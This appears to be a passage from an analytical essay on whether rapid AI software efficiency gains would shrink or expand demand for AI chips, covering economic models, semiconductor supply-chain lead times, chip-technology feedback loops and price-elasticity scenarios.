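Wiesner and colleagues argue that there is no natural limit to how much compute reasoning models can use. Older language models learned from text written by people, and good text was in limited supply. A reasoning model can produce its own practice problems, check its answers and learn from the results. It can also use more compute on each question. In Tree-of-Thought, for example, a model explores several partial solutions at once, scores them and abandons the weak ones, so more compute lets it search more widely. Wiesner and colleagues expect that if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, users would put the extra capacity into deeper reasoning and wider use. They don't think efficiency will limit data centres' energy use, so they recommend caps or taxes.

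People won't necessarily pay for more compute just because a model can use it. Wiesner and colleagues say that performance keeps improving with exponential increases in compute, so each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. Like the chess robot, a buyer who values every step equally would use the same amount of compute however efficient the software became. For compute use to rise, later steps have to be worth more than earlier ones, as they might be if a little more reasoning turned a failed drug into one that worked. Many tasks, such as preparing an invoice, have no later steps once the result is correct.

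Wiesner and colleagues argue for unlimited demand mainly by citing plans for enormous data centres, which reflect what companies hope to sell. Their argument is much more convincing for scientific research, where there is always a harder problem, and for contests such as lawsuits and financial trading, where each side pays to out-think the other. Nobody knows how large these uses would become compared with routine work.

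### An economy limited by compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which people never have enough. (Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) For each kind of work, he writes

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. If AI can't do the work at all, α is infinite. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work. He then assumes that the world's compute, Q, grows without limit.

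He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level without holding anything up. As compute grows, AI takes on all of the bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back everything else. If all work is bottleneck work, total output ends up as

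Y = A × (Q + H)

Total compute keeps growing, but the amount needed to replace all human workers does not. In the long run, output therefore grows at the same rate as compute, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips.

In this model, a worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them, and a chip earns A times the compute it provides. So if one H100 can replace an engineer, the engineer's pay must equal the chip's rent. Patel keeps the pay at $250,000 and concludes that the rent will rise to match it, but the two would also be equal if the pay fell to $26,000.

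Restrepo's model gives Patel some support. It implies that if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, workers' total pay can't fall below what it was before AI, because people could always go on producing things among themselves as before. Engineers' pay could still fall while other workers' pay rose.

The model also implies that better software makes chips more valuable. If a superintelligence halved α for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so A and the rent of every chip would double. Replacing a person would take half as much compute at twice the rent, so people's pay would stay the same.

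All of this assumes what economists call constant returns to scale, which here means that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Restrepo measures output by its value to consumers, so the assumption implies that people never have enough. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion* that people can have enough, that they shift their spending towards things like healthcare and education as they get richer, and that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much compute there is. If extra work became less valuable, A would fall as compute grew, and companies would stop buying chips once the rent no longer covered the cost.

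Thompson and colleagues also criticise Restrepo for assuming growth in compute without explaining it. They point out that AI might remain more expensive than people for many tasks, in which case compute could settle at a fixed level. Restrepo's model is therefore more useful for working out what would happen if wants were unlimited than for establishing that they are.

Science could keep demand growing for longer. When Restrepo lets AI do research as well, the long-run growth rate of output becomes

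g × (1 + 1/β)

where g is the growth rate of compute and β again measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, output grows at twice the rate of compute. Even then it doesn't explode unless the supply of compute does.

### When AI systems do the buying

Human attention limited the demand for phones and online video, but one person can have a thousand agents working at once. If agents decided for themselves what to run, working hours would no longer limit demand as they do in Kharazian's data, though budgets still would. An agent can pay a second agent, which can pay a third, and each uses chips, but somebody has to want the final result enough to cover the cost of the whole chain.

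An agent's purchases may also depend on who supplies the agent. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that charges by the token earns more when its agents use more tokens, and customers may struggle to tell which tokens the job needed. An agent that answered only to the customer could constantly compare sellers and send each task to the cheapest model able to do it. Chip demand could differ considerably between the two cases even if people wanted the same work done.

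In the long run Restrepo describes, most income goes to the owners of compute, so their wants would matter most to demand. If there were only a few owners, they could consume only so much, and demand for chips would depend heavily on whether they invested the rest in more compute. Restrepo suggests that governments could share the income through a universal payment, or treat compute as a public resource. Billions of people can't afford a private tutor or a good lawyer today, and if they had the money to pay for AI versions, demand would take much longer to run out.

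## Whether AI could expand chip production at the same time

The world's supply of chips limits how much AI work can be done, regardless of demand. A superintelligence that made its software more efficient could also help design and build chips, and each kind of progress would make the other more valuable. But software can improve within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

### From design to working chip

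Nvidia, Google and other companies design AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that will hold many chips, and builds up the circuits in layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A laser in the machine hits tiny droplets of tin so hard that they give off ultraviolet light, and the light prints a pattern on the wafer. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 20 of these printing steps. (Names like "3-nanometre" refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers are newer.)

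SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory by stacking several chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package. The finished chip needs a data centre and electricity.

Most of the lead times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The figures for manufacture and packaging come from a separate Epoch AI study of the supply chain. The figure for a new factory comes from TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, whom SemiWiki quotes as saying there are no shortcuts.

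| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| New generation of chip designs | about 2 years, at Nvidia's recent pace |
| New factory | 2–3 years to build, then 1–2 years to reach full output |
| Major upgrade of an existing factory | about 2 years |
| Delivery of lithography machines | 12–18 months |
| Manufacture of the processor | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Packaging with memory | about 8 weeks before the chip ships |
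| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Large power plant | 2–3 years |

Builders can sometimes finish data centres much faster than this. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Nobody has built a leading-edge chip factory nearly that quickly.

According to CNAS, AI companies were most often short of electricity in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026, the tightest limits were on processors and memory. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) describes an October earnings call in which ASML said its main customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. ASML doesn't expect to make enough chipmaking machines to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, even after planned increases, and some customers already want to order for 2030.

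TSMC can't expand 3-nanometre production just by buying more machines, because the machines have to stand in a cleanroom and it has run out of cleanroom space for them (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company plans to start production at four new 3-nanometre factories, two in 2027 and two in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

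Memory may stay scarce for longer. A gigabyte of the stacked memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each generation of AI chips uses more stacked memory. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030, according to CNAS. Packaging capacity, which limited production in 2023, was still in short supply in the spring of 2026, but the shortage was easing.

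### Where the growth in computing power comes from

Despite the shortages, AI companies' computing power has been growing about threefold a year. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host whose argument about chip rents appeared in the previous section, breaks this into

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

The wafers in the last factor used to go to phones, laptops and other devices. AI companies outbid the makers of those devices, so AI chip production could grow much faster than chip production as a whole. This can continue only until AI takes all the wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers will rise 1.4-fold, from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Taking every remaining wafer after that would increase AI's supply by only another 16%. Growth would then come only from better chips and new factories,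 at 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Epoch AI's study of the supply chain found that AI chips already used over 90% of the stacked memory and advanced packaging, both of which AI processors need to work. It also found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's 3-nanometre to 5-nanometre processor wafers in 2025, which would leave room for AI's share to grow eightfold. The actual room is smaller, because the study counts a wider range of factories and leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres also need. TSMC uses part of that room when it converts 5-nanometre equipment.

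TSMC's revenue also suggests that the shift is well advanced. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If TSMC had replaced all its smartphone revenue with computing revenue, the computing total would have been 31% higher.

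Chiam and colleagues calculate that a smaller shift, moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI, would produce about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The extra chips would therefore amount to about half a year's supply for one company, if there were enough memory for them.

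Patel's total of 3 looks slightly high for the world as a whole, since Epoch AI's figure for the year to autumn 2026 is 2.6-fold. If better chips and new factories contributed what Patel says, the shift of wafers must have contributed about 1.5-fold rather than 1.8-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the capacity added each quarter is slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

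The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

The factor of 1.4 for better chips seems about right, or a little high. The long-run rate of 1.6-fold is higher, but part of that improvement came from using less precise numbers, since halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

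The supply of EUV machines provides a check on the factor of 1.2 for new factories. Dylan Patel said in March that chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them. ASML plans to make about 65 in 2026 and, if both planned increases happen, about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Starting from 275, the total would grow by about 25% a year, to 340, 425 and then 535. ASML's 2027 model also processes 13% more wafers an hour than the current one. So 1.2 may be slightly low for the late 2020s, but there is no sign of a jump to 2 or 3.

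### What AI has done for chip design

A superintelligence could try to raise the 1.4 by designing better chips. AI has helped with chip design for some years, with modest results so far.

The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which its researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where on a chip to put large blocks such as memory. A neural network places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on wire length and crowding. Training on earlier chips improves its layouts for new ones. The researchers reported that in under six hours it could match or beat layouts that had taken engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs.

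Other specialists in chip design weren't convinced. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results and reported in 2023 that older methods generally did better, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. AlphaChip's developers replied that Kahng's group hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power than the original work. *Nature* looked into the criticisms, then kept the paper and added an addendum in 2024.

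Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute because the TPU designs are secret. It also matters less for chip demand than its intensity suggests. Google reports that AlphaChip shortened the wires in the blocks it placed on a 2024 TPU by about 6% compared with the engineers' layouts. That gain is useful but tiny compared with the change from one generation of chips to the next.

AlphaEvolve, the system that improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU.

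### The chip technology loop

Forethought describes a much more ambitious version, a chip technology feedback loop in which AI does all the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, including work on materials and manufacturing methods. The better chips run more and better AI researchers, which improve the chips further. Forethought compares this loop with the software and chip production loops using numbers it calls very rough.

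| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

The chances are for each loop alone, and they assume that AI has already taken over all of the work and that regulation or war doesn't get in the way. The chance is about 75% with software and chip technology together, and about 90% with all three loops.

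The 65% figure rests on a strong historical record. Each doubling of spending on hardware research has coincided with about five doublings in computation per dollar, so r was about 5, compared with central estimates of about 1.2 for software. But the spending paid for laboratories and test equipment as well as people. If AI supplied more thinking while the laboratories and equipment stayed fixed, the return would be lower. On the simplest assumptions, progress would still accelerate if thinking accounted for more than a fifth of the research effort. It might not if experiments on new materials take just as long no matter how many AI researchers are available.

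Forethought also expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI, so training data is hard to get. Chip research tasks are also more varied, and physical experiments give feedback more slowly than software tests.

Of the 6 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, only about 2 are achievable with the current way of making chips. At 1.4-fold a year, those 2 would take about 14 years. The rest would need a quite different technology that came close to the physical limit on the energy used to erase information. An AI that came close to that limit within a few years would have to change the factories as well as the chip designs.

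### Robots that build factories

In the chip production loop, robots would mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Forethought considers this loop the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so each doubling takes about the same time. If the robots also get any better at their work, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Scarce materials could limit the expansion of chip production if each tonne of ore took more and more work to extract. Forethought answers that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. That record comes from a period when industry took decades to double, so it is weaker evidence about an industry that doubles every year and has to open mines at the same rate.

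Growth can also accelerate and still be slow for a long time. If the first doubling of chip production took five years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, production would take more than 13 years to grow eightfold. To triple production every year through new factories alone, the industry would have to double it every seven or eight months. At a growth factor of 1.2 a year, production doubles about every four years.

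Robots would greatly increase chip supply only if they also built factories much faster than people do. Forethought thinks AI would work on this, and points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their brains, in days. It grants that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips may take longer to make. ASML's machines are a better guide to the near future. Their parts come from specialised suppliers in California, Connecticut and Europe, and Dylan Patel said in March that these suppliers hadn't yet tried to expand massively.

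The process might begin before robots are ready. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), another Forethought piece, predicts that AI will first direct human workers, who could build and run factories with much less training than they need now.

The 5 orders of magnitude of room for growth come from the energy available on Earth, and Forethought adds another 9 if machines could capture all of the sun's output from space. At the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts. A hundred thousand times that would be thousands of terawatts, on the order of a hundred times all current human energy use. People would presumably object to where power plants were being built long before that point.

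### Doing both

Gains in software efficiency and chip capacity multiply. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year and chip capacity grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold in one year and 900-fold in two. Over two years, software alone would give 100-fold growth and chips alone 9-fold. Even if growth in chip capacity fell to 1.7-fold a year, as it might when there are no more wafers to take from phones, effective compute would still grow about 290-fold in two years.

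Designing the software and the chip together can bring further gains. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarises his view that several 2-fold gains can combine into a 100-fold gain if engineers design the model, its low-level programs and the chip to fit each other. His example is DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to suit a particular generation of Nvidia chips. The model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. But a 100-fold gain would take between six and seven separate doublings, and software gains have tended to overlap when researchers measured them together.

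The same AI researchers can't work on software and chips at once, so a superintelligence, or the company that owned it, would have to divide their time. The model of returns to research gives a rule for this. Let R_s and R_h be all the research done so far on software and on chip hardware, and let r_s and r_h be the returns. Effective compute on a given number of chips is then proportional to

R_s^(r_s) × R_h^(r_h)

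A little extra research on software raises this by a fraction r_s ÷ R_s for each unit of research, and a little extra research on hardware raises it by r_h ÷ R_h. The planner should put the next researcher wherever the fraction is larger, until the two are equal. In the long run, total research on the two is therefore in proportion to their returns. If r_s is 1.2 and r_h is 2, three-eighths of all research goes to software and five-eighths to hardware. (The 2 is only an illustration, somewhat above the 1 that acceleration requires and well below the historical 5.)

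This leaves out delays, which favour software at the start because it can run immediately on chips that are already installed. Better chip designs require new chips, so they would hardly matter if people stopped buying them. The delay is less of a disadvantage when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips installed during that year make up more than 60% of it by the end.

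Forethought expects anyone in a hurry to start with the software improvements that take the least time, then move to chip designs that existing factories can make, and then look for faster ways to build factories, in roughly that order. The case for working on chips is stronger if software progress runs out early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software is too weak for progress to accelerate at all.

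Until robots can build chip factories, building them mostly takes money and construction workers rather than AI researchers. A planner could therefore order factories on the first day without taking any effort away from software. It would have good reason to do so, because if software efficiency triples every year, a chip that arrives in three years will do 27 times as much AI work as the same chip does today.

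Ordering EUV machines early is also fairly cheap. Dylan Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, including memory, needs about 2 million passes through an EUV machine. One machine can process about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. About 3.5 machines can therefore do the passes for a gigawatt of chips every year. They cost $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centre. A planner unsure whether it would want the chips could buy the machines now and decide about the data centres later. It would still need somewhere to put the machines and a supplier who could make them in time.

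### Betting on a factory

The companies that decide how many chip factories to build worry about losing money, and progress in software can make them more cautious. Suppose a chipmaker is planning a factory that will open in three years. If software efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a given amount of AI work will need 1/27 as much compute by the time the factory opens. If it grows 10-fold a year, the same work will need 1/1,000 as much. Both rates are within the range of the estimates, yet the compute needed differs by a factor of about 37. Depending on how much more AI work people want by then, the factory could be far too small at one rate and half empty at the other.

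Past gluts have made chipmakers cautious about expanding. During the shortage after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers that expanded in response ended up with too much capacity. Repeated cycles of this kind have shrunk the memory business from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already come out. CNAS blames this caution for part of the shortage in 2026.

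Epoch AI argued in its work on lead times that buyers also hold back, because investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when they don't know what it will earn. They will expand one step at a time and check the results before deciding on the next. Each tenfold step also takes about a year longer than the last, because it requires larger projects, such as a power plant or a new chip factory. By this reasoning, a single company would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implied. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but its more recent figure for growth in OpenAI's spending is 3-fold a year, so the slowdown hadn't yet appeared by late 2026.

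Chipmakers also kept their investment plans despite the prospect of better software. Wei told analysts in October that more efficient open models would make AI easier to adopt and so increase demand for advanced chips. TSMC kept its planned investment for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion, and expects to spend considerably more in 2026–2028 than in 2023–2025. ASML says its customers have become more confident because their own customers are signing long-term commitments. These commitments shift some of the risk from the factory owner to the chip buyer, who has to pay even if software makes the chips unnecessary.

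But this confidence can disappear much faster than a factory can open. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if the biggest buyers slowed their spending because of borrowing costs or because laboratories held back new models. If a sudden gain in efficiency also slowed spending and investors cancelled factories, chipmakers would lack that capacity for several years after people found new uses for AI.

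Politics could also limit expansion. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and a more capable AI would not remove these problems just by designing a better chip. Only a month earlier, TSMC had reported that its own teams had checked on American data centres and their power supplies and found things going well.

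A shortage of sites would eventually affect chip factories too. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Construction might also move elsewhere. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states would play a larger part in an expansion based on factories than in one based on software, because they can build industry quickly and have fewer rules to slow it down.

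## Whether efficiency could outrun demand

Software can improve much faster than the stock of chips can change, so the number of chips left idle after a large efficiency gain would depend mainly on how quickly people found more work for AI to do.

### A thousandfold gain in one year

Suppose software efficiency rises 1,000-fold in a year. That is 100 times Ho's best guess for a recent year, but only a hundredth of the growth Davidson would call a software explosion.

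If chip rents stay the same and AI companies pass on the whole saving, a thousandfold gain in efficiency cuts the price of AI work a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 1.2, buyers would then want about 4,000 times as much work, which would take about four times as many chips. At 0.8, they would want about 250 times as much work, which would take about a quarter as many chips. The evidence on buyers is compatible with either elasticity, and it comes from much smaller price changes, so applying it to a thousandfold fall is a long extrapolation.

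The speed of the gain matters because demand also grows for reasons other than price. Suppose the elasticity is 0.8, and new customers and new uses would double demand every year even at constant prices. If the thousandfold gain takes three years, this other growth multiplies demand by 8, and buyers want twice as many chips as at the start. If it takes one year, the other growth only doubles demand, and buyers want half as many chips as at the start.

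Rents wouldn't really stay the same, though. If p is the new rent as a multiple of the old one, E the gain in efficiency and e the elasticity, then

chips wanted = E^(e−1) ÷ p^e

Chips ordered before the efficiency gain would keep arriving, so suppose the stock grows 2.6-fold during the year, as the world's AI computing power did in the year to autumn 2026. At an elasticity of 1.2, buyers want more chips than there are, and rents rise by about 43%. At an elasticity of 0.8, rents have to fall by about 95% before buyers will use all the chips. An H100 that rented for $2.95 an hour would then rent for 16 cents, not far above the cost of its electricity.

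### When buyers need time

Even a 250-fold increase in AI work would be large for a single year. The number of tokens processed worldwide has been growing about 10-fold a year, with new products and new customers as well as lower prices contributing to that growth.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A drug company with a backlog of untested compounds has little reason to pay for a thousand times as many. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such obstacles as permanent and want to know how institutions could test drugs faster, but reforming a regulator takes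 longer than installing new software.

There are signs of this delay inside companies too. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole has not had a productivity boom. The fast teams get in the way of the legal, marketing and engineering departments, and nobody has worked out how to coordinate them. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, in which only 37% said that AI had contributed to their operating profit.

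If buyers respond slowly to a gain in efficiency, there can be a surplus of chips even if demand is elastic in the long run. With the same thousandfold gain and an elasticity of 1.2, buyers will eventually want about 4,000 times as much AI work. Suppose the gain comes all at once, and each year buyers close half of the remaining gap, measured in orders of magnitude. After one year they use 63 times as much AI work as before, because 63 × 63 is about 4,000.

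| Years after the gain | AI work, relative to before | Chips needed, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 times | 0.06 |
| 2 | 500 times | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,400 times | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2,400 times | 2.4 |
| Eventually | 4,000 times | 4 |

If chip rents stayed at their old level, the world would have more chips than it needed for about two and a half years, and would then have too few. If buyers made only a quarter of their remaining adjustment each year, the surplus would last more than six years.

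Slow adoption creates a surplus when efficiency gains speed up, not when they continue at a steady rate. If software has been getting three times as efficient every year for a long time, buyers are still responding to earlier gains, which makes up for their slow response to the newest one. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software could therefore produce a surplus even if decades of ordinary progress had not.

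### Who could use the spare chips

AI developers could use spare chips immediately for experiments, larger training runs or more copies of an AI researcher, without waiting for other companies to reorganise.

Developers could probably use many of the chips that customers no longer need. Suppose that half of all AI compute serves customers and half goes to research and training, roughly as at OpenAI in 2025. In the first year of the example above, customers need only 6% of their half. To keep every chip in use, developers would have to nearly double the compute they use for research and training, or increase it about fivefold if the stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold. The leading laboratories' compute has been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate a fivefold increase would take less than two years.

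Customers would also have to pay for the extra chips. If their budgets stayed the same, they could afford to rent five times as many only if rents fell by about four-fifths. The chips would be in use, but each would earn its owner only about a fifth of the old rent, so few people would buy new ones at the old price.

Developers' budgets might grow, because a laboratory whose AI had just made software a thousand times more efficient could easily raise money, and its rivals would want to catch up. If experiments limit the speed of research, each extra chip would also be worth more to a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers. But investors pay for research because they expect customers later, and they might not wait several years for them. The laboratories' demand for compute is therefore a good reason to doubt that many chips would sit idle, but a weaker reason to expect chip orders to continue.

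### Why orders fall harder than use

Suppose the world has 1 unit of chips at the start of a year, buyers want it to have 3 by the end, and owners retire a fifth of their opening stock each year. Buyers order 2.2 units in the first year, 2 for growth and 0.2 for replacement. If they still want 3 units the following year, they order only 0.6, to replace the chips that are retired. Orders fall by 73% even though chip use hasn't fallen.

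Orders would stay at 2.2 units only if buyers wanted 4.6 units by the end of the second year, 53% more than they already had. Chip use can therefore grow by half in a year while chipmakers sell slightly less than before. If buyers wanted 10% fewer chips than they already had, orders would fall by 86%, and if they wanted 20% fewer, they would order none.

An elasticity of 0.8 is much worse for chipmakers, because buyers then want only a quarter of their old stock. If they retire a fifth of their remaining chips each year, they will take about six years to reach that level and need no replacements until then.

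In the example of slow adoption, buyers would order nothing for two years. In the third, they would order about 30% more than in the year before the gain, if the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year until then. By that time, chipmakers might have cancelled the factories they needed to fill those orders.

Real orders would fluctuate less than this. Buyers who expected demand to recover would keep ordering some chips, and long-term contracts would oblige others to. Owners might also replace old chips early, because new ones do more work with the same electricity and many sites can't get more power. But buyers who have borrowed heavily may have to stop ordering suddenly. Arab News reports a Federal Reserve warning that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the 2023 total. If rents fell by four-fifths, many of these companies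 would struggle to repay their debt, whatever they expected demand to be in three years.

### Four cases

The table below combines two speeds of software progress with two kinds of demand. Slow progress means software gets three times as efficient each year, and fast progress means the thousandfold gain in one year. Elastic demand has a long-run elasticity of 1.2. Saturated demand means buyers want a fixed amount of AI work, however cheap it gets.

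| Case | Chip use | Orders | Rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gains, elastic demand | Rises 25% a year from lower prices, plus growth from new uses | Stay high while growth continues, but fall if it slows | Steady, or rising when factories can't keep up |
| Slow gains, saturated demand | Falls by two-thirds a year | Nearly stop | Fall towards running costs over a year or two |
| Fast gains, elastic demand | Customers' use falls at first, then rises to four times the old level | Collapse for a year or two, then exceed the old level | Fall sharply, then rise above the old level |
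| Fast gains, saturated demand | Falls to a thousandth | Stop for many years | Fall to running costs, and owners switch most chips off |

Saturated demand hurts chipmakers more than rapid efficiency gains do. If people want a fixed amount of AI work and owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, the remaining chips can do all the work as long as efficiency improves by 25% a year. Nearly every estimate of software progress is higher than that. If demand is elastic, even a thousandfold efficiency gain in a single year causes only a temporary slump, though it could bankrupt some companies.

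The two saturated cases are extreme, though, because people would have to stop finding new uses for AI altogether.

### Telling the cases apart

Prices give some indication of whether demand is elastic or saturated. If it is elastic, the price of tokens can fall without chip rents falling, because cheaper tokens bring in enough extra work to keep the chips busy. If it is saturated, both should fall.

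Flight (2026) applied this test in *Elastic Expectations*, an August note for the trading firm Citadel Securities. Token prices and chip rents had both fallen into mid-June, which worried him because it suggested that demand was weakening. Token prices then fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August, but H100 rents, which had fallen 41% from a peak in May, rose 20% from their June low. Flight tentatively concluded that cheaper AI was leading people to use much more of it.

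He also used Ramp's data on firms' spending. In July, spending per employee rose by 49% among the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, 25% among the top tenth, and 9% at the median firm. If the full 40% fall in price had happened by then and caused all of the increase, the elasticity would be about 1.8 for the top 1% and 1.2 for the median firm. Neither condition holds, and spending in Ramp's data was flat in the autumn, just after July's jump.

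Rents have supported Flight's argument better than spending has. He put the rent on a B200 at about $6.17 an hour in August, and another source put it at $9.52 by late November. But rents can stay high for reasons that have little to do with how customers respond to price. Laboratories may want more chips for research, or chipmakers may be short of memory. Token prices can also fall because AI companies accept lower profits.

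Flight also found that in mid-July, renting an H100 at short notice cost about 13% more than renting one on a three-year contract. For a B200, the difference was 8%. The people signing those contracts evidently didn't expect software to make most chips unnecessary within three years, or they would have demanded a far bigger discount. They may have been wrong, and Flight warns that a sudden improvement in model design could reduce the compute needed for a given amount of intelligence.

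*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) compares AI with older products. People now use about 25,000 times as much artificial light as they once did, but light became so cheap that spending on it has stayed flat as a share of the economy. Spending on copper grew along with its use. Tunguz thinks chips have looked more like copper so far, since chip rents rose 48% over the past year and the cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by 30% to 50% when leases came up for renewal.

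His estimates of elasticity, 4.3 on Ramp and 6.8 on OpenRouter, are much too high because they attribute all of the growth in use to lower prices. His comparison of rents with token prices is more useful. If rents start to fall in 2027 as quickly as token prices, the case for elastic demand will look much weaker.

### Two projections with opposite assumptions

A study of electricity demand finds that efficiency could easily win. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to GCAM, a large model of energy, land use and the economy, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. They calculate electricity use as

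electricity = operations performed × energy per operation

In Kim and colleagues' baseline, the energy per operation never improves, and AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 and 830 by 2050, or roughly a tenth of American electricity. In their "Rapid" case, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and AI's electricity use drops so far that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test.

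This is because demand in the model grows very slowly. The baseline holds the energy per operation fixed, so if electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, AI computation also only doubles. In the real world, AI's computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. Chips already improve slightly faster than in the "Rapid" case, yet AI's electricity use keeps rising.

Kim and colleagues also report that varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5%, which they attribute partly to the high fixed costs of AI systems. But they held the energy per operation fixed in these tests, so there was little to change the price of computing and little for buyers to respond to. The result doesn't show that people would ignore a large fall in the price of AI work.

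Income mattered far more. The baseline has an income elasticity of 2.5, meaning that demand for AI computing rises by 2.5% when incomes rise by 1%. Raising it to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. The speed and duration of efficiency gains also matter. In the "Rapid" case, growing demand pushes electricity use up only once the gains level off. With slower gains, electricity use starts rising sooner, even though efficiency keeps improving. The difference can shift when electricity use starts rising by decades. This finding probably applies to software too, but the study's numbers don't, because it measures AI services in operations and so can't account for software that gets more done with each operation.

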